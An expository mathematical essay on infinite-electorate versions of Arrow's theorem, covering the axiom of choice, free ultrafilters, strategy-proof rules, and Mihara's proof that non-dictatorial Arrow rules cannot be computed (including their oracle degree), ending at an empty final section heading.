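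Without the axiom of choice, an infinite electorate doesn't guarantee an escape from Arrow's theorem. Brunner and Mihara call a set of two or more raters "Arrow finite" if every Arrow rule on it has a dictator. In ZFC, these are exactly the finite sets. But they report H. J. Skala's result that ZF alone can't prove this, because in some models of ZF (mathematical universes in which its axioms hold) an infinite set is Arrow finite. Other models contain an infinite set that can't be divided into two infinite parts. On such a set, the cofinite coalitions (those containing all but finitely many raters) form an ultrafilter, so society can avoid a dictator by following whichever side is cofinite.

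Weakening the idea of a "large" coalition doesn't avoid the problem. In *Infinite Lotteries, large and small sets*, Lauwers (2017) found that even under very weak conditions, proving that probabilities can be assigned to sets of natural numbers requires a non-constructive axiom like choice.

### An election by coin toss

Suppose raters 0, 1, 2 and so on each toss a fair coin and vote for x on heads and y on tails, and an ultrafilter rule picks the winner. Blackwell and Diaconis (1996) prove in *A Non-Measurable Tail Set* that the event that x wins has no probability, even though its chance would seem to be one half. They credit the underlying argument to a 1938 paper by Wacław Sierpiński.

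Suppose the event did have a probability p. Changing finitely many ballots never alters the verdict, because a large coalition stays large when it gains or loses finitely many raters. No finite batch of ballots therefore carries any information about the winner. By Kolmogorov's zero–one law, an event of this kind has probability 0 or 1. This is because the event is independent of every finite batch of ballots, hence of the whole sequence, and hence of itself. Independence from itself means that p = p × p, which holds only when p is 0 or 1.

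Swapping heads and tails for every rater always reverses the verdict, because exactly one of the two coalitions is large. The coins are fair, so the swapped ballots are exactly as likely as the originals. So x and y have the same chance of winning, and p must be one half. But p also had to be 0 or 1, so the event cannot have a probability. Mathematicians call such an event non-measurable.

The probability that x wins has no useful bounds either. Suppose some event of positive probability guaranteed that x wins. We can enlarge this event to include every set of ballots that differs from one of its own in finitely many places, and x still wins in all of them. Finite changes don't affect the enlarged event, so its probability is 1. Then x would win with probability 1, which the swap rules out. The same argument applies to y, so we can say only that the probability that x wins lies between 0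 and 1.

By contrast, x wins with probability one half if rater 17 is a dictator or if a majority of 1,001 raters decides. An event can depend on infinitely many raters and still have a probability. For example, the probability that infinitely many raters toss heads is 1.

The coin toss also shows why choice is needed here. Robert Solovay built a model of ZF in which every set of real numbers is measurable, although, as Litak notes, the construction assumes the consistency of a very large kind of infinite set. *A Non-Measurable Set from Coin-Flips* (Holroyd and Soo, 2006) cites Solovay's theorem to show that nobody can construct a non-measurable set in ZF without choice. An infinite sequence of coin tosses is in effect a real number written in binary, so in Solovay's model the event "x wins" would have a probability. The coin-toss argument shows that it can't have one, so in that model the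 raters 0, 1, 2 and so on have no free ultrafilter, and every Arrow rule for them has a dictator.

### Which rules anyone can describe

Brunner and Mihara examine a different kind of model, in which raters have no features beyond the observable coalitions they belong to. They fix a group of permitted rearrangements of the raters. The model contains an Arrow rule only if one can sort the raters into finitely many observable classes so that permitted rearrangements within the classes never change the social ranking. They regard this as a minimal requirement for a rule that anyone can describe, and call rules that fail it "empirically meaningless". Their main theorem is that a non-dictatorial Arrow rule meets this requirement exactly when the model contains a free ultrafilter on the set of raters.

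If every set of raters is observable and every rearrangement is permitted, no such rule passes. Suppose a rule treats raters equally within each of finitely many classes. Exactly one of those classes is decisive, and it must be infinite because there is no dictator. If two equal halves of that class disagree, exchanging their rankings reverses the result, as it does for the even and odd raters, so the rule does not treat raters in that class equally.

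Some non-dictatorial rules do pass in other settings, such as when only finite and cofinite coalitions are observable, or when the only permitted rearrangements move finitely many raters. One can even start with any free ultrafilter and permit only the rearrangements that leave it unchanged. The rule it defines then passes automatically. Brunner and Mihara say that this amounts to declaring the ultrafilter describable.

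The test seems too strict for numbered raters. In a hierarchy, for example, rater 0 decides, rater 1 breaks any ties, rater 2 breaks the remaining ties, and so on. This rule fails the test because it distinguishes between infinitely many raters, yet that description of it is complete. The description does, however, depend on which rater has which number, and no description of such a rule can avoid this. For an unrestricted electorate, even using the numbers doesn't provide a description of the ultrafilter rule, because they order the raters but not their uncountably many coalitions.

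### Whether social choice should assume it

Litak argues that results like Fishburn's have no place in social choice theory. He applies a standard from the economist Werner Hildenbrand, who used infinite economies to study large finite ones and held that economists must show that the infinite case is relevant to the finite one. Fishburn's theorem doesn't meet this standard. Arrow's conditions force a dictator in every finite electorate, however large, so the infinite rule doesn't approximate any rule available to a finite group. This objection holds even if one accepts the axiom of choice.

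Litak's second argument uses the axiom of determinacy, which contradicts the axiom of choice. It is about games in which two players take turns naming whole numbers forever, and a set fixed in advance specifies which infinite sequences are wins for the first player. Under this axiom, one of the players has a winning strategy in every such game. Litak shows that ZF and the axiom of determinacy together imply that every Arrow rule for countably many raters has a dictator.

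His proof uses a game in which Ann and Ben take turns claiming finite groups of unclaimed raters. Ann moves first and wins if the raters she claims over the whole game form a decisive coalition. Suppose the rule has no dictator, so that adding or removing finitely many raters never changes whether a coalition is decisive.

If Ann had a winning strategy, Ben could ignore her opening group and follow that strategy himself, skipping any raters she had already claimed. He would end up with a decisive coalition, and Ann would lose because her coalition doesn't overlap with his. If instead Ben had a winning strategy, he could also claim the lowest-numbered free rater on every turn while following it, so that every rater is eventually claimed. Ann's coalition would not be decisive, so Ben's would be. But Ann could then open by claiming nobody and play Ben's strategy herself, which would give her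 the decisive coalition. So neither player has a winning strategy, which contradicts determinacy.

Litak proposes that economists use only principles consistent with both the axiom of choice and the axiom of determinacy, such as dependent choice. He doesn't want them to replace choice with determinacy, which he accepts is no more constructive. Consistency with both is necessary but not sufficient, since under determinacy some uncountable sets still have free ultrafilters.

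A mathematician who accepts choice can reply that a theorem doesn't become doubtful because a rival axiom contradicts it. But Litak's result can also be read without giving up choice. Set theorists usually study determinacy as a statement about a smaller universe, made up of the sets that can be built in stages from the real numbers. If certain very large infinite sets exist, determinacy holds in that smaller universe even though choice holds in the full one. Every Arrow rule for countably many raters in the smaller universe then has a dictator, so the non-dictatorial rules all lie outside it, which matters more to anyone who wants to use a rule than whether the axiom of choice is true.

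### Strategy-proof rules and a constructive version

The same dependence on the axiom of choice appears in work on honest voting. A rule that selects a single winner is strategy-proof if no rater can get a preferred result by misreporting their ranking. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem states that, with finitely many raters and at least three alternatives that can win, every strategy-proof rule has a dictator. *Stability of social choices in infinitely large societies* (Pazner and Wesley, 1977) proved that with infinitely many raters there is a non-dictatorial rule that no coalition can manipulate. *Existence of a Coalitionally Strategyproof Social Choice Function* (Mihara, 2001) explains that this proof relies on a free ultrafilter.

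The rule selects the alternative that a large coalition ranks first. Suppose x wins and every member of some coalition prefers w. None of them ranks x first, so even if they misreport their preferences, a large coalition still reports x as its first choice and x still wins.

Stopping a single rater from manipulating the result is much easier and doesn't need the axiom of choice. For example, a rule could go through the alternatives in the order x, y, z and select the first one that infinitely many raters rank first. No single ballot can change the result, but a coalition can. If the even-numbered raters rank y first and the odd-numbered raters rank z first, x second and y third, the rule selects y, and the odd-numbered raters can get x by ranking it first instead. Mihara points out that coalitions matter especially when each rater represents one of a few experts in one of infinitely many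 states of the world, because a single expert can then form an infinite coalition on her own.

In a second paper, *Cheatproofness Properties of the Plurality Rule in Large Societies*, Pazner and Wesley (1975) looked for an explicit rule. They fixed a countable collection of coalitions and required only that, for almost every profile, none of these coalitions could gain by misreporting. Mihara objects that their rule selects the same alternative for almost all profiles.

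His own version restricts the electorate instead. Only countably many coalitions are describable, including all the finite ones, and for each alternative the raters who rank it first must form a describable coalition. The planner lists the describable coalitions as C₀, C₁, C₂ and so on, and accepts each one if it has infinitely many raters in common with all the coalitions accepted so far. The accepted coalitions form a free ultrafilter, and the proof doesn't use the axiom of choice. If the even-numbered raters come first on the list, the planner accepts them and later rejects the odd-numbered ones. Reversing their order reverses the result. (The procedure is explicit, but that doesn't make it a program, because no program can always tell whether infinitely many raters belong to a given coalition.)

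### What "use a free ultrafilter" leaves open

Suppose the instruction for an unrestricted electorate is "use a free ultrafilter", and the raters are numbered from 1. Everyone whose number begins with the digit 1 prefers x to y, and everyone else prefers y to x. The first group includes 111 of the first 999 raters, or one-ninth, but 1,111 of the first 1,999, or about five-ninths. Its share keeps moving between these values as the list grows. Blackwell and Diaconis use the same set to criticise a method related to free ultrafilters, which extends ordinary long-run shares to every set of whole numbers. Such an extension can give this set any value from one-ninth to five-ninths. In their view, the proof that such extensions exist gives "the illusion of a concrete useful construction with little content".

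One team's ultrafilter can contain this group while the other team's contains the group's complement. The teams then announce opposite winners, though neither has made a mistake. When nobody is indifferent between x and y, the instruction determines the result only if all but finitely many raters agree.

Negotiating over one split at a time would not help, because there are infinitely many splits. If the teams adopted Mihara's procedure with a shared list of describable coalitions, they would follow the same rule for the electorates it covers, but the instruction would have to include the list and its order.

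## Why a program that runs such a rule must have a dictator

If a program executes an Arrow rule for raters 0, 1, 2 and so on, the rule has a dictator. A team told to "use a free ultrafilter" therefore can't write a program for any such rule it picks. This holds whether the program reads ballots one at a time or receives a finite description of the whole electorate. In the first case, the program has to stop with almost all ballots unread. In the second, it has information about every rater, but if it could execute a rule without a dictator, it could also be used to solve the halting problem.

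### Reading ballots one at a time

Suppose there are three alternatives, so each ballot is one of 13 rankings, and any combination of ballots can occur. The program may ask for any rater's ballot and may use the ballots it has read to choose whom to ask next. It must eventually stop and output a social ranking, whatever the ballots are.

If a program can read ten ballots for one profile and a million for another, with no upper limit, then there is some profile on which it never stops. For example, "keep reading until someone ranks A first, then copy that ballot" has no limit, and it never stops if nobody ranks A first. The following argument shows that every program without a limit fails to stop on some profile.

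Suppose there is no limit on how many ballots the program might read, and that it never asks the same rater twice. Its first request always goes to the same rater, because it has no ballots yet on which to base a choice. That rater can return any of 13 rankings. If there were a limit on the number of further ballots read after each ranking, the largest of the 13 limits, plus one for the ballot just read, would be a limit for all profiles. So there is at least one ranking after which the number of further ballots has no limit. If the rater returns that ranking, the same reasoning applies to the program's next request, and to every request after it. This fixes one ballot after another, and the program reads forever on any profile that contains all these ballots.

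A program that stops on every profile therefore reads at most some fixed number n of ballots. This compactness argument requires finitely many alternatives, because an infinite collection of limits may not have a largest member.

The program may consult different raters in different profiles, but only finitely many raters can ever affect the result. If n is 3, there is one possible first request, at most 13 second requests and at most 169 third requests, for a total of at most 183 raters. We can therefore treat the rule as a rule for this finite committee. It satisfies unanimity and independence on the committee if it does so on the whole electorate, because everyone outside the committee can copy one of its members without affecting the result. By Arrow's theorem, some committee member is a dictator, and since ballots from outside the committee don't affect the result, she is a dictator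 for the whole electorate too.

No program that reads ballots and always stops can take account of every rater, even if its rule violates Arrow's conditions. For example, a program can compute the Borda count of raters 0 to 999, but it then ignores all the others.

For Arrow rules there is also a shorter proof. Suppose a rule has no dictator and every rater prefers x to y. A program for the rule reads, say, 1,000 ballots, stops and correctly reports that society prefers x. Now suppose every rater whose ballot it didn't read prefers y instead. The program reads the same 1,000 ballots and again reports x. But under an Arrow rule with no dictator, any coalition that leaves out only finitely many raters is decisive. All except 1,000 raters now prefer y, so society does too, and the report is wrong. A program that never gives a wrong answer for such a rule therefore can't report even a unanimous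 preference, however many ballots it reads. The proof also works with infinitely many alternatives.

Tanaka (2008), in *Mathematical Studies of Social Choice Theory I*, proved a closely related result using "type two" machines, which read an infinite sequence one symbol at a time. His theorem covers rules that select a single winner from strict rankings and that no coalition can manipulate. A machine can compute such a rule if and only if the rule has a dictator, whose ballot the machine reads to find the winner. For the case without a dictator, Tanaka considers a profile in which the raters fall into finitely many groups, only one of them infinite. The infinite group is decisive, but no machine can tell after finitely many steps which group that is.

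### Describing the whole electorate

These proofs rely on the program leaving some ballots unread, so they don't apply to a program whose input describes every rater's ballot. In Mihara's setting, the input is a single number that encodes three membership tests, which determine whether a given rater prefers x, prefers y or is indifferent.

Mihara calls a social welfare function pairwise computable if, for each pair of alternatives x and y, there is a program that, given any correct description of the raters' preferences between x and y, stops and outputs 1 if society prefers x to y and 0 if not. An output of 0 can mean either that society prefers y or that there is a tie. Running the program for the reversed pair shows which.

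This requirement is weak. Each pair may have its own program, and nobody needs a method for finding the right one. (Mihara calls the version with a single program for all pairs strong pairwise computability.) The program may also do anything with an input that doesn't describe an electorate. An impossibility result for this requirement also covers every stricter one.

Working pair by pair also avoids a problem with coding whole profiles, because the raters' preferences on a single pair always have a code. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (2023), a survey of Mihara's work, shows that if there are infinitely many alternatives, there are uncountably many admissible profiles even when all raters agree. For any set of alternatives, all raters might prefer every member to every non-member and be indifferent otherwise. An infinite set has uncountably many subsets, but there are only countably many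 codes, so most of these profiles have no code.

A single pair is enough because of independence. Mihara suggests treating independence as part of the computability requirement, because it keeps the necessary information finite.

Mihara proved that every pairwise computable social welfare function that satisfies unanimity and independence has a dictator. In his words, this "severely limits on practical grounds" Fishburn's escape from Arrow's theorem.

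### The proof

Suppose a rule satisfies unanimity and independence, has no dictator and is pairwise computable. Then a program can determine whether any coalition is decisive, given a membership test for it. The program reverses the test's answers to get a test for the complement. It then describes an electorate in which the coalition prefers x, its complement prefers y and nobody is indifferent, and runs the rule's program for x and y on this description. By the Kirman–Sondermann theorem, exactly one of the two groups is decisive, so the output is 1 if the coalition is decisive and 0 if its complement is.

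The second step turns any program into a coalition. Given a program with code e, rater u belongs to the coalition if the program, run on its own code, stops within u steps. This membership test always gives an answer because it never runs the program for more than u steps. Writing the test is also mechanical and doesn't require knowing whether the program ever stops.

If e stops after s steps, the coalition contains rater s and every later rater, so it leaves out only finitely many raters. Because the rule has no dictator, this coalition is decisive. If e never stops, the coalition is empty, so by unanimity it is not decisive. A program that can determine whether the coalition is decisive can therefore determine whether e stops on its own code. No program can do that for every e, so the rule is not pairwise computable.

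Two small programs illustrate the two cases. Both start with 10 and repeatedly subtract 3. Program P stops when the result is below 0, and program Q stops when the result is exactly 0. Neither uses its input, so running them on their own codes makes no difference. If each subtraction counts as one step, the electorates are as follows.

| Rater | Result after that many subtractions | Preference in P's electorate | Preference in Q's electorate |
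|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | y | y |
| 1 | 7 | y | y |
| 2 | 4 | y | y |
| 3 | 1 | y | y |
| 4 | −2 | x | y |
| 5 and later | P has stopped; Q continues with −5, −8 and so on | x | y |

Program P stops after four steps, so everyone except raters 0 to 3 prefers x, and a rule without a dictator must rank x above y. Program Q skips from 1 to −2 and never reaches 0, so every rater prefers y, and the rule must rank y above x.

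A rule that copies rater 1,000 also ranks x above y in P's electorate and y above x in Q's. But in general its ranking only shows whether a program stops within 1,000 steps, which anyone can find out by running the program that long. A rule without a dictator must respond to a change of opinion no matter how late in the list it comes.

The construction also works for programs whose behavior is harder to determine than that of P and Q. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured, in effect, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can go through the even numbers and stop at the first counterexample. In the corresponding electorate, each rater's ballot takes only a finite calculation, yet society prefers x if and only if Goldbach was wrong. An official who could always apply the rule could settle the conjecture, and every other question about whether a program stops,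 without doing any mathematics beyond writing the description.

Mihara presents the theorem as strengthening an argument by the economist Friedrich Hayek about central planning. Hayek held that economic knowledge is dispersed among many people, and that assuming a single mind has all of it trivialises the problem. Mihara's planner has a complete description of everyone's preferences on the pair in question, but still cannot execute the rule. This is a narrow addition to Hayek's case, because it concerns only rules that meet Arrow's conditions without a dictator. The planner could execute many rules that violate independence if she were willing to consider only a fixed finite group of raters.

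### Dictators are necessary but not sufficient

A program can execute the rule that copies rater 0 on every pair. It takes the first of the three tests, applies it to rater 0 and outputs the answer. The same program works for all pairs, so the rule meets even the strong version of Mihara's requirement.

Other dictatorial rules are not computable. In Mihara's example, rater 0 decides every pair on which she has a preference, and a free ultrafilter decides the rest. Rater 0 is a dictator because the definition concerns only her strict preferences. Given any coalition, suppose its members other than rater 0 prefer x to y and everyone else, including rater 0, is indifferent. Society then prefers x exactly if the ultrafilter contains the coalition, because removing one rater never changes whether a free ultrafilter contains a coalition. A program for this rule could therefore decide whether the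 ultrafilter contains any given coalition, which would again solve the halting problem. Eastaugh observes that the decisive coalitions of such a rule are easy to compute, because they are the ones that contain the dictator, even though the rule itself is not computable.

Ultrafilters are only one source of the difficulty. The endless hierarchy, in which each rater breaks the ties that earlier raters leave, doesn't need the axiom of choice, but no program can execute it. A program can go down the list until it finds someone with a preference between x and y. If everyone is indifferent, it will search forever, but pairwise computability requires it to stop and output 0. To see that every other program fails too, suppose rater u prefers x to y if program e has stopped within u steps and is indifferent otherwise. Society then prefers x exactly if e stops, so a program that executed the hierarchy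 could determine whether any given program stops, which is impossible. If the hierarchy ended with rater 99, and society were indifferent whenever all 100 raters were, a program could execute it.

When a rule is pairwise computable, we can find its dictator by searching through the raters. For each rater in turn, we describe an electorate in which she alone prefers x to y and everyone else prefers y to x, and we run the rule's program on it. If the output is 1, she has won against everyone else on one pair, so by the contagion lemma she is a dictator. Mihara's theorem guarantees that the search succeeds.

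For Arrow rules in general there is no such guarantee. If no dictator exists, the search goes on forever without ever showing that there is none. Tanaka connects this with the "limited principle of omniscience", the claim that every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s either is all 0s or contains a 1. This is true in ordinary mathematics, but constructive mathematicians don't accept it because they require a method for establishing which case holds, and inspecting finitely many terms may not settle that. Tanaka shows that the principle is equivalent to the claim that every Arrow rule for an infinite society either has a dictator or has none. He also shows that no algorithm can decide in general whether an Arrow rule has a dictator, and that this is equivalent to the unsolvability of the halting problem.

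### Inputs that describe no electorate

Pairwise computability doesn't restrict what the program does on illegitimate inputs, which are numbers that don't describe any electorate. An input is illegitimate if its tests place some rater in two of the three groups or in none, or if one of the tests runs forever on some rater. The program might still output a verdict, and the official might not notice that anything was wrong.

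To prevent this, Mihara considers requiring the program either to output 2 for every illegitimate input or to run forever on all such inputs. He proves that no social welfare function satisfying independence can meet either requirement, not even the one that copies rater 0.

His proof uses advanced computability theory, but a more elementary argument gives the same result. If a program met either requirement, we could list exactly the legitimate inputs by running it on all inputs in parallel and recording those for which it outputs 0 or 1. Every decidable coalition can be the one that prefers x, so taking the first test in each listed input would give us every correct membership test and nothing else. We can call these tests T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on.

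Now define a new coalition that contains rater u exactly if Tᵤ excludes her. A program can test membership by finding Tᵤ in the list, applying it to rater u and reversing the answer. This program is a correct membership test, so it must be in the list, say as T₅₀. But then T₅₀ admits rater 50 exactly if T₅₀ excludes her, which is a contradiction. So no program can list the legitimate inputs, and neither requirement can be met.

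Mihara regards the problem as minor, because a planner can restrict herself to inputs she can prove are legitimate, even though no procedure will supply a proof in every case. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* goes further, arguing that a correctly organised vote always produces a valid code, so the problem could arise only through human error. That seems too quick, because the problem can arise even when the vote is organised carefully. In the drug regulator example, each expert has to submit a finite rule that covers infinitely many states, and a rule may work on the first million states but run forever on a later one.

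The regulator could solve this by accepting only rules written in a limited programming language that fixes each loop's number of repetitions before the loop starts. Every program in such a language stops. Some decidable coalitions cannot be described in this language, by the same argument that produced the contradiction for T₅₀. But the regulator can check any submission by confirming that it follows the language's grammar and gives a yes or no answer.

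This removes illegitimate inputs without weakening Mihara's theorem. The membership test in his proof runs a program for u steps, which the limited language can express as a loop with u repetitions. A non-dictatorial Arrow rule for these electorates would still solve the halting problem, so the impossibility doesn't result from illegitimate inputs that nobody can detect.

### Lewis's earlier theorem

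Lewis (1988) combined Arrow's theorem with computability before Mihara did. In *An infinite version of Arrow's theorem in the effective setting*, he looked for infinite versions of the theorem that don't need the axiom of choice and come with algorithms for identifying the dictators. His raters are also the natural numbers, and he allows at most countably many alternatives. He admits a profile only if a single program can determine every rater's preference on every pair of alternatives. This is stricter than Mihara's condition, which allows a separate program for each pair.

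Lewis concluded that computable social welfare functions have dictators, but in a much weaker sense than Arrow's. According to Mihara, Lewis claims only that in each profile there is some rater whose preferences society follows, and that rater may differ from one profile to another. Mihara proves that the same rater prevails in every profile.

With finitely many alternatives, every Arrow rule has Lewis's property, even those without a dictator. In the earlier example, raters are split into three groups by the remainder when their number is divided by 3, and society adopts one group's ranking. If that group is the one with remainder 1, then raters 1, 4, 7 and so on are all "dictators" in Lewis's sense. Rater 1 agrees with society only because she is in that group. If she changed her ballot, society's ranking would stay the same and she would no longer be a "dictator".

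The two senses of "dictator" are closer when there are infinitely many alternatives. Suppose the alternatives are numbered and each rater ranks them in numerical order, except that rater u swaps alternatives u and u + 1. Only one rater dissents from the numerical order on any pair of neighbours, and nobody dissents on other pairs. A non-dictatorial Arrow rule must therefore rank all the alternatives in numerical order. Every rater disagrees with this ranking about one pair, so the profile has no "dictator" even in the weak sense. With infinitely many alternatives, then, a proof of Lewis's claim for an Arrow rule would also prove that the rule has a real dictator.

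Mihara also notes that Lewis states his result without mentioning unanimity or independence, and considers this an oversight. It must be, because the result is false without unanimity. A rule that always returns the ranking A, B, C is computable but has no dictator, since its ranking matches no rater's when all of them rank C, B, A.

### Whether real electorates need so many coalitions

One could reasonably object that a rule needs to work only for plausible electorates, and that a program might be able to run such a rule. Real electorates don't produce every coalition that a program can describe, and few people's preferences depend on when a computation stops. Mihara defends his domain in his 1999 paper by pointing out that it restricts only how preferences may differ between individuals, and doesn't artificially restrict any individual's preferences. This is a good reason not to regard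 the domain as too small, but it doesn't answer the objection that the domain is too large.

The proof uses very few electorates, which is a problem for the objection. In each of them, either everyone prefers y, or the raters prefer y up to some point in the list and x from then on. Both patterns can arise in ordinary cases. Suppose the raters are successive generations, x is reopening a contaminated site and y is keeping it closed, and each generation prefers x if the clean-up has finished by its time and y otherwise. A planner might be able to calculate how far the clean-up will have progressed by any given date, yet be unable to tell whether it will ever finish. Excluding coalitions such as the even-numbered raters would make the domain much smaller, but it would not remove any of the electorates the proof uses.

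Whether a program can apply the rule depends more on how the generations' opinions are described than on how varied the coalitions are. A program could apply the rule immediately if every description had to state the generation at which opinion changes, or that it never does, but not if the description only gives a way to calculate each generation's opinion separately.

Eastaugh gives an example of each kind. In both, the only coalitions are the finite ones and those that leave out finitely many raters, so both have the same non-dictatorial ultrafilter. One uses a natural coding of these coalitions, and a program can run a rule based on that ultrafilter. The other codes some of the coalitions through the progress of a computation, much as Mihara's proof does, and every non-dictatorial Arrow rule for that society could be used to solve the halting problem. Someone who wants to avoid Mihara's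 theorem by restricting the electorate must therefore specify how people will describe their preferences and show that a program can extract the long-run pattern from those descriptions.

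## How far from computable the rules are, and the restricted cases that can be computed

No program can run a non-dictatorial Arrow rule on every electorate that programs can describe. Logicians compare the difficulty of tasks that no program can do by asking what extra help a program would need to do them. By this measure, these rules are harder than the halting problem, though at least one of them is no harder than telling whether a program stops on only finitely many inputs. For some narrower electorates, a program can run such a rule without extra help.

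### Oracles and jumps

An oracle for a set of numbers is an imagined device that answers any question of the form "Is this number in the set?" A program with an oracle can use the answers to decide what to do next, but it can make only finitely many queries before it stops. If a program with an oracle for some set can do a task, the task is no harder than deciding which numbers are in that set.

The oracle 0′ (read "zero jump") solves the halting problem, so it can also decide whether some number has a property that a program can check. For example, to find out whether a decidable coalition has any members, we write a program that searches the raters and stops at the first member, then ask the oracle whether it stops. We could settle Goldbach's conjecture the same way, by asking whether a program that searches for a counterexample stops.

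Telling whether a coalition has infinitely many members is harder. With 0′, a program can check for a member after rater 0, after rater 1 and so on. This search ends only if the coalition is finite, when it reaches a rater with no members after her. Telling whether the search ends is a halting problem for programs that can consult 0′, and the oracle 0″, the second jump, solves it. Turing's argument still works when programs can consult an oracle, so no program with 0′ can solve this halting problem in every case.

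Mihara uses an oracle equivalent to 0″ called Fin, the set of codes of programs that stop on only finitely many inputs. An algorithm with access to Fin can decide whether a decidable coalition is finite, because any membership test can be turned into a program that stops on the coalition's members and runs forever on everyone else. Every question for Fin can be mechanically translated into a question for 0″, and vice versa.

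Mihara's impossibility proof shows that anyone who could apply a non-dictatorial Arrow rule to all describable electorates could solve the halting problem, so every such rule is at least as hard to compute as 0′.

### Mihara's explicit rule

In his 1999 paper, Mihara gave an upper bound by constructing a rule. Like his strategy-proof rule, it goes through a list of coalitions and admits each one that has infinitely many raters in common with all those admitted so far. This list contains all the decidable coalitions. Society prefers x to y exactly when the rule admits the coalition of raters who prefer x to y.

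To apply the rule, an official only has to track one coalition, the raters who belong to every coalition admitted so far. This coalition starts as the whole electorate. Suppose the list begins with the six coalitions below.

| Coalition considered | Members in the running coalition | Decision | Running coalition afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 0, 2, 4, … | Admit | Even numbers |
| Multiples of 3 | 0, 6, 12, … | Admit | Multiples of 6 |
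| Odd numbers | None | Reject | Multiples of 6 |
| Everyone except rater 0 | 6, 12, 18, … | Admit | Positive multiples of 6 |
| Multiples of 4 | 12, 24, 36, … | Admit | Positive multiples of 12 |
| Raters 0 to 999 | 12, 24, …, 996 | Reject | Positive multiples of 12 |

If the even-numbered raters prefer x to y and the odd-numbered raters prefer y to x, society prefers x. Society also prefers x if the raters whose numbers are multiples of 3 prefer x and the other two-thirds of the list prefer y.

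The official needs 0″ to produce the list, which no program can do, and to find out whether each listed coalition has infinitely many members in the running coalition. A correct membership test must answer yes or no for every rater. With 0′, a program can check a proposed test on one rater after another and stop if it finds a rater on whom the test runs forever. With 0″, the official can determine whether this check ever stops, and so whether the test is correct.

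Given a description of the electorate, the official takes the test for the coalition that prefers x to y and works through the list until that test appears. The verdict is the decision at that point in the list. Every correct test appears somewhere in the list, so the procedure always stops after finitely many questions. It never uses the tests for the raters who prefer y or are indifferent.

Many tests describe the same coalition, so that coalition appears on the list repeatedly, but the rule decides it the same way each time. If the rule has admitted a coalition, the running coalition lies entirely inside it from then on, so the rule will admit it again. If the rule has rejected a coalition, only finitely many of its members were in the running coalition. The running coalition can only shrink, so the rule will reject that coalition again.

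The rule also admits exactly one of any coalition and its complement. Once it admits one, no member of the running coalition belongs to the other, so the rule rejects the other. If it rejects one, the running coalition is still infinite and all but finitely many of its members belong to the other, so the rule admits the other.

Mihara describes his aim as making the invisible dictator "more visible". The running coalition does this by describing more and more specifically whose preferences count. After the six steps in the table, the description is "a rater whose number is a positive multiple of 12". As with any invisible dictator, no single rater fits every later description.

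Mihara warns that his theorem compares the difficulty of two problems and doesn't show that anyone can compute the rule. Rice's theorem states that no program can determine in every case, from another program's code, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all such functions have the property or none do. This casts doubt on the assumption that an official can recognise finite coalitions, although economic models sometimes assume that people can recognise what class something belongs to without being able to identify it exactly. Mihara leaves open the philosophical question of whether a person could do what no program can, but sees no strong case for supposing that someone always could.

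The difficulty can arise at the first step. Suppose the first coalition on the list consists of the raters whose number is the smaller of two primes that differ by 2, such as 3, 5, 11 and 17. A short program can test whether a rater belongs to this coalition, but determining whether the coalition is infinite means solving the unsolved twin prime problem. An official without an oracle would have to do that before considering the second coalition.

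### Why the halting problem is not enough

Every non-dictatorial Arrow rule for the decidable coalitions is at least as hard as 0′, and Mihara's rule is no harder than 0″. Mihara left open whether 0′ is enough to compute some other such rule, and Eastaugh described the question as still open in 2024.

The answer to Mihara's question is no. This follows from a short argument, and also from a lemma about ultrafilters in *Limit Computability and Ultrafilters*, by Andrews, Cai and colleagues. The paper doesn't discuss social choice, so applying the lemma to the question is a derivation, not a result from the paper.

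The argument uses the limit lemma, a standard result that *Finite combinatorics and computability theory* (2026) states in general form. A program with access to 0′ can compute an answer exactly when an ordinary program can produce an endless series of guesses that eventually settles on that answer. The ordinary program may change its guess any finite number of times and need not be able to detect which change is the last.

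We can produce such guesses from an official's procedure that uses 0′. For guess s, we run the procedure for s steps. Whenever it queries 0′ about whether a program stops, we answer yes if that program stops within s steps and no otherwise. If the procedure doesn't finish in that time, we guess that society doesn't prefer x. With correct answers, the procedure makes only finitely many queries before it stops. Once s is large enough, our answers to all of them are correct, and so is every later guess.

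Suppose the official's procedure correctly applies a non-dictatorial Arrow rule. We can construct an electorate for which it fails. Rater s prefers x to y if guess s for this electorate is that society doesn't prefer x to y. Otherwise she prefers y to x.

Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem makes this definition legitimate, even though the guesses depend on a description of the electorate and the electorate depends on the guesses. The theorem states that we can write a program that uses its own code as data. The membership test for the raters who prefer x takes a number s, uses its own code to write down the description of the electorate, works out guess s and does the opposite. It always gives an answer, because the official's procedure has to stop after s steps, even if it starts running the membership test itself.

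The coalition that prefers x is therefore decidable, so the official's procedure must be correct for it. If society prefers x, the guesses eventually settle on x, so all raters after some point prefer y. Only finitely many raters then prefer x, so a rule without a dictator must rank y above x. If society doesn't prefer x, all raters after some point prefer x, so the rule must rank x above y. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no such procedure exists, even if the official can use a different one for each pair of alternatives.

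For example, suppose an official makes guess s by counting the ballots of raters 0 to s − 1 and naming the leader, or y if there is a tie. Guess 0 is y because there are no ballots yet, so rater 0 prefers x. Guess 1 is x, so rater 1 prefers y. Guess 2 is y because the ballots are tied, so rater 2 prefers x. This pattern continues, with even-numbered raters preferring x and odd-numbered raters preferring y, so the guesses never settle.

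Suppose she tries to fix this by limiting herself to ten changes. She makes the tenth at guess 10, which is y, and keeps that verdict. Every rater from 10 on then prefers x. Only raters 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 prefer y, so a rule without a dictator must rank x above y, and her final verdict is wrong.

An official therefore cannot apply these rules even by publishing provisional results and correcting them later. That method would work for the electorates in Mihara's impossibility proof, where either everyone prefers y or all raters from some point on prefer x. She could announce y at first and switch to x if she ever found a rater who preferred x. She would change her verdict at most once, but she could never declare y final.

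The lemma by Andrews and colleagues gives a stronger result without the recursion theorem. They number all the programs that might produce guesses and construct a list of decidable coalitions, one for each program. Rater k belongs to coalition e if program e's last guess about coalition e within k steps is that the coalition loses. If program e's guesses settle, its final answer about coalition e is wrong. A single program can generate membership tests for the whole list, and the same list shows, for every non-dictatorial Arrow rule, that the rule cannot be computed with 0′.

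So every non-dictatorial Arrow rule for the decidable coalitions is strictly harder to compute than the halting problem, but this doesn't show that every such rule is as hard as 0″.

### Specifying a rule without being able to apply it

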